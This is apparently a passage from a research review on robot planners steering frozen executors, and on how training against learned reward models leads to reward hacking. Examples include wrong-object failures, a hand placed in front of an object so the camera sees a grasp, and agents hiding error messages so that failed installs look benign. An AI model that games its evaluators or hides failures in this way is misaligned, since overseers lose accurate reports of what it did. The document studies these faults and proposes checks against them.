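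Search did not remove all the harm. When a person reworded the microwave task as "put the bowl on top of the oven and close the door", steering cut success from 66.7 to 46.7 per cent. In simulation, it cut success from 40 to 30 per cent on an untrained task of putting tomato sauce and butter in a basket. Before calibration, the predictor allowed steering in 61 per cent of harmful cases on hardware and 39 per cent in simulation. Calibration reduced these rates to 2 and 9 per cent.

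### Wording learned from reward

Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Grounder*, trained a planner directly by reinforcement learning, again with real task success as the reward and a frozen VLA as the executor. The planner sees the scene once, writes one command and keeps it for the whole attempt. For each scene, the VLA executes several commands sampled from the planner, and training compares their scores. The trained planner replaced "bread" with "brown round object" and "champagne glass" with "tall white glass".

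On a benchmark of symbols such as arrows and weather icons, a planner trained with reinforcement learning raised the average success of one frozen VLA, OpenVLA, from 24.4 to 63.9 per cent. The same planner with the same prompt but no reinforcement learning reached only 34.6 per cent. The untrained planner already had instructions to describe objects as the robot might see them, so most of the gain came from learning which descriptions this kind of executor could use.

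Rewording a command often does not change the executor's behaviour, which Shodiev and colleagues call language aliasing. If every command in a group produces the same behaviour, the scores differ only by chance and the planner learns nothing useful from them. They therefore prompted the planner to vary colours, shapes and positions instead of grammar. Aliasing would also make a planner slower to discover a quirk that fools a reward model, since a planner that tries only superficial rewrites may never trigger it.

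The learned commands mostly kept the meaning of the task. In an automatic audit of 6,416 commands for tasks with several objects, 98.89 per cent named the same object and destination as the original instruction, although the auditing model came from the same family as the planner. On these tasks, a planner trained with OpenVLA as its executor also raised the success rate of another VLA, π0, from 20.6 to 29.7 per cent, slightly more than a planner trained with π0 did. Some of what the planner learned must therefore have been how to describe tasks more clearly, rather than the quirks of one VLA.

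### The form of a command

A planner can vary the form of a command as well as its wording. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs to accept commands in several forms: whole tasks, subtasks, simple motions, points in the image and paths for the gripper. When a person acted as the planner and could use any form, the robot solved nearly every task. No single form was best for every task. Points worked well for unfamiliar objects, and motions for tasks that involved left and right.

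When told to "move left", the robot usually moved left and down towards an object it could pick up. If it was already holding something, it might move left and up towards a container. Chen and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the training data, where moving left was normally part of a useful task. A planner can therefore trigger a complete, purposeful action with a short, vague command, and the scene helps determine which action.

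Other commands failed repeatedly. In one run, a planner that could issue only subtasks gave the command "grasp the screw". The VLA did not recognise the screw and picked up a toy corn cob. The planner issued commands to release the corn and try again, but the robot picked up the corn again, and on the next two attempts it picked up a mushroom. Across such multi-step tasks, this planner completed 64 per cent of the steps on average, compared with 84 per cent for the same language model when it could also use motions and points.

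This planner, Gemini 3.0, received no training on the robot. It used the earlier commands and camera images to detect when a command had failed, then switched to another form. A capable language model can therefore learn some of an executor's quirks within a single attempt. Chen and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to learn them more thoroughly.

### Replacing success with a learned score

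Jeong and colleagues would have to change very little in their search to guide it with a learned reward model. They would rank the 16 command sequences by the model's score instead of by real success, and keep the highest.

Suppose the original instruction succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and plainly fails in the rest. A rewritten sequence succeeds in 30, but in another 40 the executor places the wrong object neatly in the basket, and the reward model scores these as successes. The search would record an improvement of 20 percentage points, although real success had fallen by 20. Running more attempts would not correct this, because the reward model would make the same mistake each time.

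The error would then affect the later stages. Distillation keeps executions judged successful, but in this example four in seven of those would be failures. The network that predicts whether steering helps would learn that it does. The calibrated test would not catch the problem, because "harmful" would now mean a fall in the reward model's score. The test could meet its 10 per cent limit while allowing every command that exchanged real successes for false positives.

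A real success signal also penalises commands that change the task. If the planner in *VLA Grounder* asks for the wrong object, it normally loses the reward, but with a learned reward model it loses the reward only if the model detects the error. Even a command that states the task correctly can produce the wrong result. If the executor chooses objects by position, it can put something else in the basket when the planner asks for the soup.

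Not every quirk would help a planner game a reward model. If an arm stops beside the right bowl, the plate is still empty, and a competent reward model should detect that. An arm that carries the wrong object to the right place is more likely to earn a high score, because the movement and the final arrangement both resemble success. The experiments on quirks measured how often executors failed, but not how often a reward model would have scored those failures as successes.

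### Faults that the planner hides

Even a planner that pursues real success can make an executor's faults harder to find. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that a high-level policy can hide bugs in the skills below it by learning to compensate for them, and advises engineers to test each skill independently.

*VLA Grounder* contains an example of such compensation. A real robot arm reached the right object in 4 of 10 trials when told to "pick up the charger", and in 8 of 10 when the planner changed the command to "pick up the white cylinder". The system worked better, but the VLA still had trouble with the word "charger". Anyone who looked only at the second result would miss this, and the problem could return in a scene with another white cylinder.

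When a learned reward model supplies the score, compensating for an executor's quirks and exploiting them to game the score look the same at the planner's level, because in both cases the planner moves away from the obvious command and the average score rises. To tell them apart, engineers need to know what the executor does with each command and whether the task succeeds.

Separate tests of the executor can supply part of this information if they record more than a single success rate. Kurihara and Sunamoto recommend letting the robot act and scoring its choice of object separately from task completion. In the cabinet task, this showed that the arm usually went to the right bowl when given synonyms, and that the failures came later. Fine-tuning the VLA on a few more names for the landmarks then raised completion to at least 98.5 per cent with cabinet synonyms absent from the new training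 data, whereas further fine-tuning on the original instructions left it at 61.5 to 65 per cent.

The repair introduced another quirk. When the instruction contained a made-up word or no landmark, the repaired VLA tended to drift towards the bowl on the cabinet. A planner could learn to trigger this quirk too, so engineers need to repeat the tests whenever they update the executor.

They should also include the commands that the trained planner has come to prefer in their tests, because a quirk that matters may appear only with a phrase that no engineer thought to try. People tend to test the instructions they would give themselves, while a planner explores far more widely during training. Shodiev and colleagues used 12,800 executions to train their planner with OpenVLA as the executor and 76,800 with π0.

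## Failures that look like success to a reward model

An executor quirk raises a planner's score only if the reward model scores the resulting failure like a success. A wrongly scored recording shows that the reward model makes mistakes. A training run in which the score rises without real success also shows that a policy can learn to cause them. Showing that a planner can cause them through its commands requires an experiment with a planner and a separate executor, but most experiments on visual reward models have trained a single policy.

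### What a reward model receives

Reward models for robots usually receive an instruction and images, often only a few. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave their reward model five evenly spaced frames from each attempt. Their simulated attempts lasted 100 to 300 steps, so 20 steps or more could pass between two frames. If the robot knocked something over and set it upright again in that time, no frame would show it.

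A single camera view omits whatever the robot's arm covers and most information about depth. The policy may have a better view than the reward model. In one of Gumbsch and colleagues' tasks, the policy used a camera mounted on the gripper while the reward model received images from across the room, so the policy could respond to details missing from the reward model's input.

Some reward models score only the final state of the scene. That state doesn't show how the robot reached it or whether it will last, so these models can score a stack of cups as a success even if it topples a second after the last frame.

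The instruction states the goal but omits requirements that people take for granted, such as letting go of an object after placing it. If the reward model receives the original task but not the planner's commands, a strange command also won't appear in its input.

In software tasks, the judge may have only a written report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses an agent that installs programs while its evaluators read a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as one that never started. The analysis assumes that the log depends only on the state of the computer. When the executor is a subagent that writes the report itself, it has even more influence over the evidence.

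Giving a judge more input does not always help. Gumbsch and colleagues found that policies learned less well when the judge received the full video than when it received five frames. They suggest that longer inputs are harder to judge. A reward model can therefore miss a difference that is plainly visible in the images it receives.

### Four causes of blind spots

Reward models can miss failures because of the camera's viewpoint. From many angles, an object held just above a towel looks like it is lying on the towel. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) reviewed robot attempts that reward models had misjudged and found that incomplete views were a recurring cause. A careful evaluator could decline to score such attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) tested 27 evaluators on real-robot videos, some of which lacked the view needed to judge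 the task, and none of the evaluators signalled that the view was missing.

Reward models miss other failures because they see only sampled frames. A slip or a drop can be very brief, and Schroeder and colleagues list missed brief events as another recurring error. Reward models also have trouble when a robot achieves something and then loses it. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, one model built specifically to compare the state before and after a change detected fewer than half of such losses. This may be partly because engineers often make training examples of lost progress by playing successful videos backwards, and a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup doesn't look like a robot dropping one.

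A reward model can also confuse one object with another. Successful demonstrations never show the wrong object in the basket, so training mainly on them gives the model little signal for telling objects apart. The model can therefore reward the VLAs that choose objects by position even when they pick the wrong one. Luo and colleagues found that optimising a robot policy against a learned reward model can increase such wrong-object failures.

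Finally, a reward model can score progress as if it were completion. Many of these models learn from labels based on elapsed time, like those in *Robometer*, so a robot that makes the expected movements without any effect can appear to be making progress. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, scores assigned during an execution followed how far along it appeared more closely than what it had achieved. Schroeder and colleagues found that models gave moderate scores when objects were only close to their goal or lined up with it. As the three-command example showed, a moderate score can be enough for a planner to exploit.

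The same survey found that the best evaluators ranked finished executions well enough for choosing among them or filtering out bad ones. Training is more demanding because a policy can change its behaviour in response to the scores.

### The hand in front of the object

The best-known viewpoint failure dates from 2017, when OpenAI was training a simulated robot to grasp objects, with people judging clips of its behaviour. Instead of gripping the object, the robot learned to hold its hand in front of it, where the camera's view made this look like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

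The trick works because an ordinary camera image does not record distance directly. In the standard pinhole model, a point at sideways position *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* from the camera appears in the image at

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where *f* is the focal length. Multiplying *X*, *Y* and *Z* by the same number leaves the image position unchanged. If the object is one metre from the camera, a hand 80 centimetres away on the same line covers it in the picture while remaining 20 centimetres short of it. The hand looks 25 per cent larger than it would at the object, but an evaluator with a few seconds per clip could easily overlook that.

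This was a single policy trained into an error that people made. It had no planner, and the policy controlled the hand's movements directly.

A planner that chooses hand positions as subgoals could learn to make failed grasps look successful. Suppose the executor moves the hand to any position it is given and then closes the fingers. A position at the object produces a real grasp in 40 per cent of attempts, because the object often slips. A position 20 centimetres nearer the camera never produces a grasp, but the reward model scores it as a success 90 per cent of the time. If each apparent success earns 1 and the reward model scores attempts at the object correctly, the two positions earn average rewards of 0.4 and 0.9, so training will favour the second.

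In that version, the executor correctly follows a bad command. An executor quirk could produce the same picture from a sensible command. The VLAs that Chen and colleagues trained accept points in the image as commands, and these points don't specify depth. If an executor tended to stop short of the object when given certain points on it, the planner could learn to choose those points. A person checking the commands would find that each one marked the right object.

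### How far off the scores are

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model received a task and a video and scored the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The paper reports the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a model's score and the correct, human-checked score. The table shows selected models, with their lowest and highest errors across the benchmark's 23 collections of recordings.

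| Model | Rank | Overall error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.100 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.158 | 1.592 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.211 | 1.366 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 0.283 | 1.789 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 0.300 | 2.070 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.607 | 1.320 | 2.733 |

The researchers trained RoboReward 8B themselves for this purpose. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 for reasoning about robots, including estimating their progress, yet it came eleventh. The variation within each row matters for a planner because a model with a low overall error may still be unreliable on the one robot and camera in use.

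The error measure does not distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. Suppose half of 100 recordings should score 5 and the other half should score 1. One model gives every success a 4 and every failure a 2, so its average error is 1. Another gives 25 of the failures a 5 and scores everything else correctly, so its average error is also 1. A planner could exploit only the second model, because it scores some failures as highly as successes.

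The benchmark also contains relatively few failures that robots produced on their own. About a third of the recordings come from a collection with natural successes and failures. The rest come from successful demonstrations, many of which the researchers turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. Those examples test whether a model takes the instruction into account and detects unfinished work, but they include few of the odd near-successes that an executor might produce.

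Lee and colleagues describe three serious scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. A robot told to pull out a drawer failed to grip the handle and slumped to one side of it, leaving the drawer closed, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. It gave only a 2 to another attempt that opened the drawer. The model also gave a 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel but ended with the monkey still hanging above it. A rule that accepted only perfect scores would have passed both failures.

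The researchers then asked the model to describe each video in detail. For the closed drawer, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. For the open one, the description ended with the gripper in front of the handle. For the monkey, it reported that the robot had placed the toy on the cloth. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence. The descriptions came from a separate prompt, so they may not explain the scores, but they contain the same errors.

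The judge makes mistakes in these examples. Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot on both tasks. Each result is based on 20 test trials.

| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The training method is somewhat like a planner above a frozen executor, because it leaves the robot policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, though a person could not interpret the noise. The robot succeeded far less often when trained on Gemini's scores than on human rewards. This could be because the robot learned to fool Gemini, or because Gemini gave real successes low scores, which would also slow learning. The results do not separate the two causes.

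In simulation, the same researchers found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But that accuracy may not carry over to new settings. When Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward's scores in their own simulated tasks, they got no useful policies. They suspect that RoboReward, which was trained on real robots, transferred poorly to simulation.

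### Policies trained into the error

Schroeder and colleagues trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, using only a reward model's estimates of progress. For each trained policy, they recorded the highest estimated progress and the highest true reward in each attempt, then averaged both over attempts. High estimated progress with low true reward indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the estimates were probably too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

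Policies trained on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini mainly failed through reward hacking. They reached a success rate of at least 50 per cent on only seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with Gemini. Policies trained with Schroeder and colleagues' reward model, SOLE-R1, reached that rate on 24 tasks, and their failures more often came from weak scores. When the researchers retrained SOLE-R1 without realistic failures, using only expert demonstrations and reversed versions of them, hacking increased substantially because the model gave high scores to states that merely looked close to the goal.

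Gumbsch and colleagues give a particularly clear example in a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, in which a robot has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, to judge at every step whether the robot had completed the task. In results averaged over five training runs, the policy's reward rose, but its true success rate stayed at zero. The model often marked the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

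A separate test of the judge helps explain the result. Gumbsch and colleagues cut successful demonstrations into clips that ended at different moments. The judge accepted 5.3 per cent of the clips that ended before the nut was on the peg, but only 0.6 per cent of those that ended in success. An unfinished attempt was therefore about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one. The policy gained little by finishing, and it could learn to reach the few unfinished states that the judge accepted.

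Scoring every step made the problem worse because a policy could collect the same false reward repeatedly. The researchers scored every step to make the hacking easy to see. In their main experiments, they gave rewards only at the end of each attempt.

In both studies, training led a single policy to exploit a judge's errors. Each policy controlled the robot's movements directly, so neither study shows whether a planner limited to an executor's existing behaviour could have found the same false positives.

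### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Gumbsch and colleagues propose a remedy, Demo2Reward, that rewrites the judge's instructions before the robot starts training and leaves the judge's parameters unchanged. They start with a few successful demonstrations, three for each simulated task, and label the moment each one succeeds. Each demonstration then yields many clips, one ending at each step.

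A second vision-language model receives the current instructions, a demonstration, the judge's error rates and some clips that the judge got wrong. It proposes new instructions, and the method keeps them if they improve this score:

$$\text{true negative rate} + 0.01 \times \text{true positive rate}$$

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Because the true positive rate has a small weight, accepting every finished clip instead of none raises the score only as much as rejecting one more percentage point of the unfinished clips. This strongly discourages false positives, but it also gives a nearly perfect score to a judge that rejects every clip. To avoid settling on such a judge, the researchers repeat the 100-step search ten times and keep the best result.

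The next table shows what the rewriting did to the judge, in per cent.

| Task | Failures accepted, before | After | Successes accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1 | 0 | 100 | 68.8 |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.3 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 1.4 | 0 | 33.3 | 6.7 |

The new instructions for the can required it to be stable inside a compartment, with the gripper motionless and no longer touching it. The judge stopped accepting unfinished clips but also rejected nearly a third of the successes. That tradeoff can be worthwhile, because a policy can still learn when only some of its successes are rewarded.

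Gumbsch and colleagues then trained policies with the rewritten instructions. In one collection of simulated tasks, success rates rose by up to 40 per cent. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy matched one trained with a manually defined success test. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than that of a policy trained with the original instructions.

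A false positive rate of zero on these clips protects less than it seems to, because every failure in the test is an unfinished part of a successful demonstration. None shows the wrong object, a dropped object or a hand placed in front of the camera, so the search does not select for instructions that exclude these failures. The researchers warn that the method could overfit to its few demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

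Some of the instructions show signs of overfitting. For a task of closing a box, one version required the robot to lift the box off the table, though the task did not call for it. Another accepted a lifted box with a green dot visible on top and did not mention whether the lid was closed. A planner whose executor tended to lift boxes could earn rewards under that second version without closing the box. Gumbsch and colleagues found that policies trained with different versions reached similar success rates, so this weakness did not ruin their own experiments.

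### When hiding a failure pays

Lang and colleagues' theory explains why limited evidence can reward concealment. It concerns a reward model trained on people's comparisons, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, but the people have only partial observations of what happened. An execution τ has a true value *G*(τ) and produces an observation *O*(τ). The evaluators form a belief *B* about which executions could have produced that observation, and judge it by the average value:

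$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\; G(\tau')$$

If a given execution always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns each execution's apparent value, up to a constant. Two executions that look identical get the same score, however much their true values differ.

The difference between apparent and true value can go either way:

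$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

Overestimation error is how much better a policy's behavior looks than it is, and underestimation error is how much worse it looks. A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error and apparent value are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and true value are both lower, meaning that it loses some true value while being underestimated less. Neither definition requires intent.

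Lang and colleagues prove that training on apparent value leads to at least one of these faults whenever the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not also have the highest apparent value. The reason is short. Write *J* for a policy's average true value, *J*_obs for its average apparent value, and put a bar over the errors to show that they are averages. Then

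$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation) or less underestimation (overjustification) than the best policy.

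Their installation example translates easily into a choice of subgoals. A subagent has installed a graphics driver and must now install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The planner can ask for the full log or for a log without error messages. If the installation fails and the log omits the error, the log looks as if the subagent had stopped after installing the driver, an outcome worth 1. Suppose the evaluators consider a hidden failure and an early stop equally likely.

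| What happens | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

The apparent value in the last row is the average of −5 and 1. On average, asking for the full log has a true and apparent value of 3.5, while asking for no error messages has a true value of 3 but an apparent value of 4.5. Training on the apparent value therefore selects the subgoal that hides the failure, which is overestimated by an average of 1.5.

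An executor quirk could have a similar effect with a more innocent command. Suppose that when the planner asks for "a short log", the subagent leaves out the error in half of its failures. This command has an apparent value of 4 and a true value of 3.25, so it still beats asking for the full log. The quirk does not have to be reliable, because the failures that the subagent does report reduce the reward no more than they would if the planner had asked for the full log.

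With these values, hiding errors stops being advantageous once evaluators believe that a silent log has more than a five-in-six chance of concealing a failure. Lang and colleagues derived this threshold and confirmed it in small simulations. Their agent was a single policy choosing commands in a terminal, so their work shows that training can lead a policy to hide failures. The versions with a planner and a subagent only apply the same arithmetic.

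With the probabilities used in this example, the trained policy still hid its errors even when the learning algorithm had an exact model of what the evaluators could observe and believe. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages are switched off, so the comparisons don't provide enough information to determine how much each kind of success is worth.

Evaluators' suspicion of silent logs can also distort training. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the best choice is to stop after the driver, for a true value of 1. If the evaluators are 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure, stopping has an apparent value of −4.4. Attempting the installation with a full log has a true and apparent value of −2.5, and attempting it with the errors hidden has an apparent value of about −2.9. Training therefore selects the attempt with a full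 log, even though the installation will probably fail, because a visible failure scores better than a sensible decision to stop. This is called overjustification.

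## A controlled test with a frozen robot policy

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo and colleagues trained a small selector to steer a robot policy whose parameters stayed fixed, using a learned reward model's score as the reward. This setup is close to a planner directing a frozen executor. They judged the robot's behavior from the simulator's record of positions and contacts, which the reward models never received. They also trained whole policies on the same rewards and ran some of them on a physical robot.

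### Noise as a command

The robot policy in these experiments is a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers, called noise, and refines them step by step into a short series of movements. Different noise can lead to different movements in the same situation. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) showed in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* that a second policy can learn which noise to supply while the diffusion policy stays frozen. They treat the frozen policy as "simply part of the environment", much as *E3-Orch* treats subagents. With accurate rewards the method works well, in some cases raising a real robot's success rate from 20 to 90 per cent in fewer than 50 attempts.

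Luo and colleagues trained their selector to choose from 24 stored noise sequences. On their drawer task it chooses once per attempt, and the frozen diffusion policy then produces 75 short series of movements. The selector corresponds to the planner, the noise sequence to the command, and the policy to the executor. The noise varies slightly at random, so the same sequence can have different results on different attempts.

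The match is imperfect. A noise sequence has no human-readable meaning, so the executor cannot misinterpret it the way a VLA can misinterpret an instruction. The quirk here is that some sequences regularly lead the robot to the wrong object. The selector also makes no multi-step plan. It begins by choosing all 24 sequences equally often, so it soon tries each one, whereas a planner that writes instructions would have to find a useful command among a vast number.

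### Tasks and rewards

In the drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or almost the same red. Luo and colleagues call a failed attempt a wrong-object failure if the robot does the requested action to the other object, either by opening the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further or by stacking the decoy. In most of the other failures, the robot achieves little.

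Luo and colleagues took their main reward from Robometer, the model by Liang and colleagues. Robometer builds on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B and estimates progress and the probability of success at each of eight frames. The reward was the success probability at the last frame. A second reward came from LIV, an older model that measures how well the final image matches the instruction. For every comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained a policy on the simulator's measure of true completion, with the same starting policy, training algorithm and number of attempts. If that policy learned the task, a failure under the learned reward could not be due to the robot being unable to do the task.

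Robometer looked like a good choice for avoiding wrong-object failures. Liang and colleagues had found that RoboReward often gave top scores to a robot that picked up the wrong object, so they trained Robometer partly on mismatched videos and instructions. When shown two videos of different tasks, Robometer picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6 per cent of the time. Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a noise policy over a frozen π0 on a real robot, and success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with RoboReward. Combining a frozen executor with a learned reward model therefore does not always lead to gaming.

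### What the selector learned

On the drawer task, training on Robometer led to gaming in every run. The table shows the number of each outcome before training, after training on Robometer and after training on true completion. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Run | Attempts | Successes: before | Robometer | True completion | Wrong-object failures: before | Robometer | True completion |
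|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO 1 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| PPO 2 | 32 | 11 | 2 | 19 | 4 | 28 | 3 |
| PPO 3 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 6 | 28 | 4 |
| GRPO 1 | 64 | 12 | 4 | 54 | 8 | 54 | 1 |
| GRPO 2 | 64 | 10 | 4 | 58 | 14 | 53 | 0 |

In GRPO 1, Robometer's mean score rose from .30 to .79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same selector trained on true completion succeeded 54 times, so the 24 sequences included good ones. Its mean Robometer score was only .62. The reward therefore favored opening the wrong drawer, and more training on it would not have corrected the first selector.

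The frozen policy's earlier training may have made the gaming easier. Before these experiments, Luo and colleagues had trained it against RoboReward-8B and then updated it on executions weighted by Robometer's scores. In an evaluation of that last update, wrong-object failures rose from 1 to 7 in 32 attempts. The quirk that the selector exploited may therefore come partly from earlier optimisation against the same reward model. The comparison between rewards is still fair because every selector steered the same policy, but fewer sequences might open the wrong drawer with an executor that had not been trained this way.

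The selector experiments included 20 training runs in total, covering both tasks, both reward models and both algorithms. Luo and colleagues counted a run as amplifying wrong-object failures if the 95 per cent interval for the change lay entirely above zero. Eleven runs met this test, and the reward model's score rose in all of them. Whether a run amplified the failures depended on the combination of reward model and scene. On the drawer task, all five runs with Robometer amplified them and none of the six with LIV did. On the stacking task, all four runs with LIV amplified them when the decoy was blue, but none did when it was nearly red. Two of the five stacking runs with Robometer amplified them, only with the near-red decoy, and success rose slightly in both runs.

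These runs also test the formula for a planner's best policy under a KL penalty, with noise sequences in place of commands. Luo and colleagues estimated each sequence's mean score and outcome rates from executions that the trained selector had not chosen. They then reweighted the sequences exponentially by mean score, setting the strength of the reweighting to match the score increase from training. Across 26 combinations of run and decoy, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. Because the size of the score increase came from the training run, the formula predicted only which outcomes would change.

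Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, offer some independent evidence from a real robot. They trained a noise policy over a frozen π0, using a reward that combined Robometer's progress estimates with a person's success label for each attempt. On a cup-stacking task, success fell from 45 per cent before training to 5 per cent after, with 20 trials each. Robometer scored the scene instead of the task. Some cups were already stacked, and it estimated that the task was about half done before the robot had moved any. Such a reward could fail by giving the robot too little incentive to act, so the fall in success is weaker evidence of gaming than the wrong-drawer counts.

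With the original Robometer, average success over three tasks was 40 per cent. After Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on recordings of failures, it was between 60 and 73 per cent, depending on where the recordings came from.

### Training the whole policy

Luo and colleagues next trained the diffusion policy itself, adjusting about 252 million parameters over 5,040 attempts per run. This removes the frozen executor, so it tests the reward model's blind spot but not a planner. The main experiments started from a policy trained only on demonstrations, which opened the right drawer in 17.2 per cent of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

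| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. Their rate of wrong-object failures was 9.2 points higher than with training on true completion (95 per cent interval about 5.4 to 13). Three further runs with each reward gave a similar result. Policies trained on the two rewards moved about equally far from the starting policy, so a difference in the amount of training cannot explain the gap.

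RoboReward-8B produced about as many wrong-object failures as Robometer, despite Robometer's advantage in the tests by Liang and colleagues. The third row uses the recipe they published for training robots with Robometer. It subtracts a penalty for each step, adds the progress estimate and ends the attempt when the success probability exceeds .6. In the selector experiments on the drawer task, that threshold would have accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures and 73 per cent of successes. It would have accepted the failures sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so a robot that opened the wrong drawer would have received fewer step penalties than one that opened the right drawer.

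Success fell in the selector runs but rose here, largely because the selectors optimised harder. They raised Robometer's mean score by .31 to .49. When Luo and colleagues trained the entire policy that the selectors had steered, the score rose by only .06, success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. These results fit the difference the formula predicts between light and heavy optimisation.

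Luo and colleagues then ran policies trained in simulation on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, in front of a cabinet matched to the simulated one. They ran 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward, divided among three training runs.

| Policy | Success, per cent | Wrong-object failures, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |

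Policies trained on Robometer had a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 points higher than those trained on true completion, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.2 to 25 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies had more of these failures than any of the three trained on true completion. There were too few trials to tell whether success rates differed between the two rewards.

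### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Lee and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy correlates with the resulting policy's performance, which supports the first check. Whole-policy training on Robometer passed both checks.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of .850. For wrong-object failures alone, the AUROC was .539, barely better than chance. The overall AUROC was higher because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong object, and Robometer separated the other 352 from successes with an AUROC of .914.

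Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task in the instruction, but not which drawer it named. Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", scores for both successes and failures fell to about .01 or .02. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged .75, while those that had opened the top one averaged .60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. The test in which Robometer matched videos to instructions drew its pairs from collections of varied tasks, including folding towels and stirring pots, so a model can do well on many of the pairs by recognising the action alone.

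The success rate rose because most of the starting policy's attempts were failures that scored very low, which brought the average score down to .32. Wrong-object failures averaged .61 and successes .64, both well above that, so the rule for light optimisation predicts that both will become more common.

Luo and colleagues tracked this shift by comparing attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. In the experiments that began with the selectors' frozen policy, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

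An engineer tracking true success would have noticed the problem in most of the selector runs, where it fell, and in the experiment by Gumbsch and colleagues, where it never rose above zero. In the whole-policy runs, true success rose from 17 to 27 per cent, so finding the fault required counting each kind of failure separately or comparing the results with those from training on true completion.

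### Predicting the failure before training

Since the average scores come from the starting policy, engineers can calculate them before any training. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy once, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring every attempt with the reward model. They then compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, the check predicts that training will make them more frequent. In their experiments, the check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

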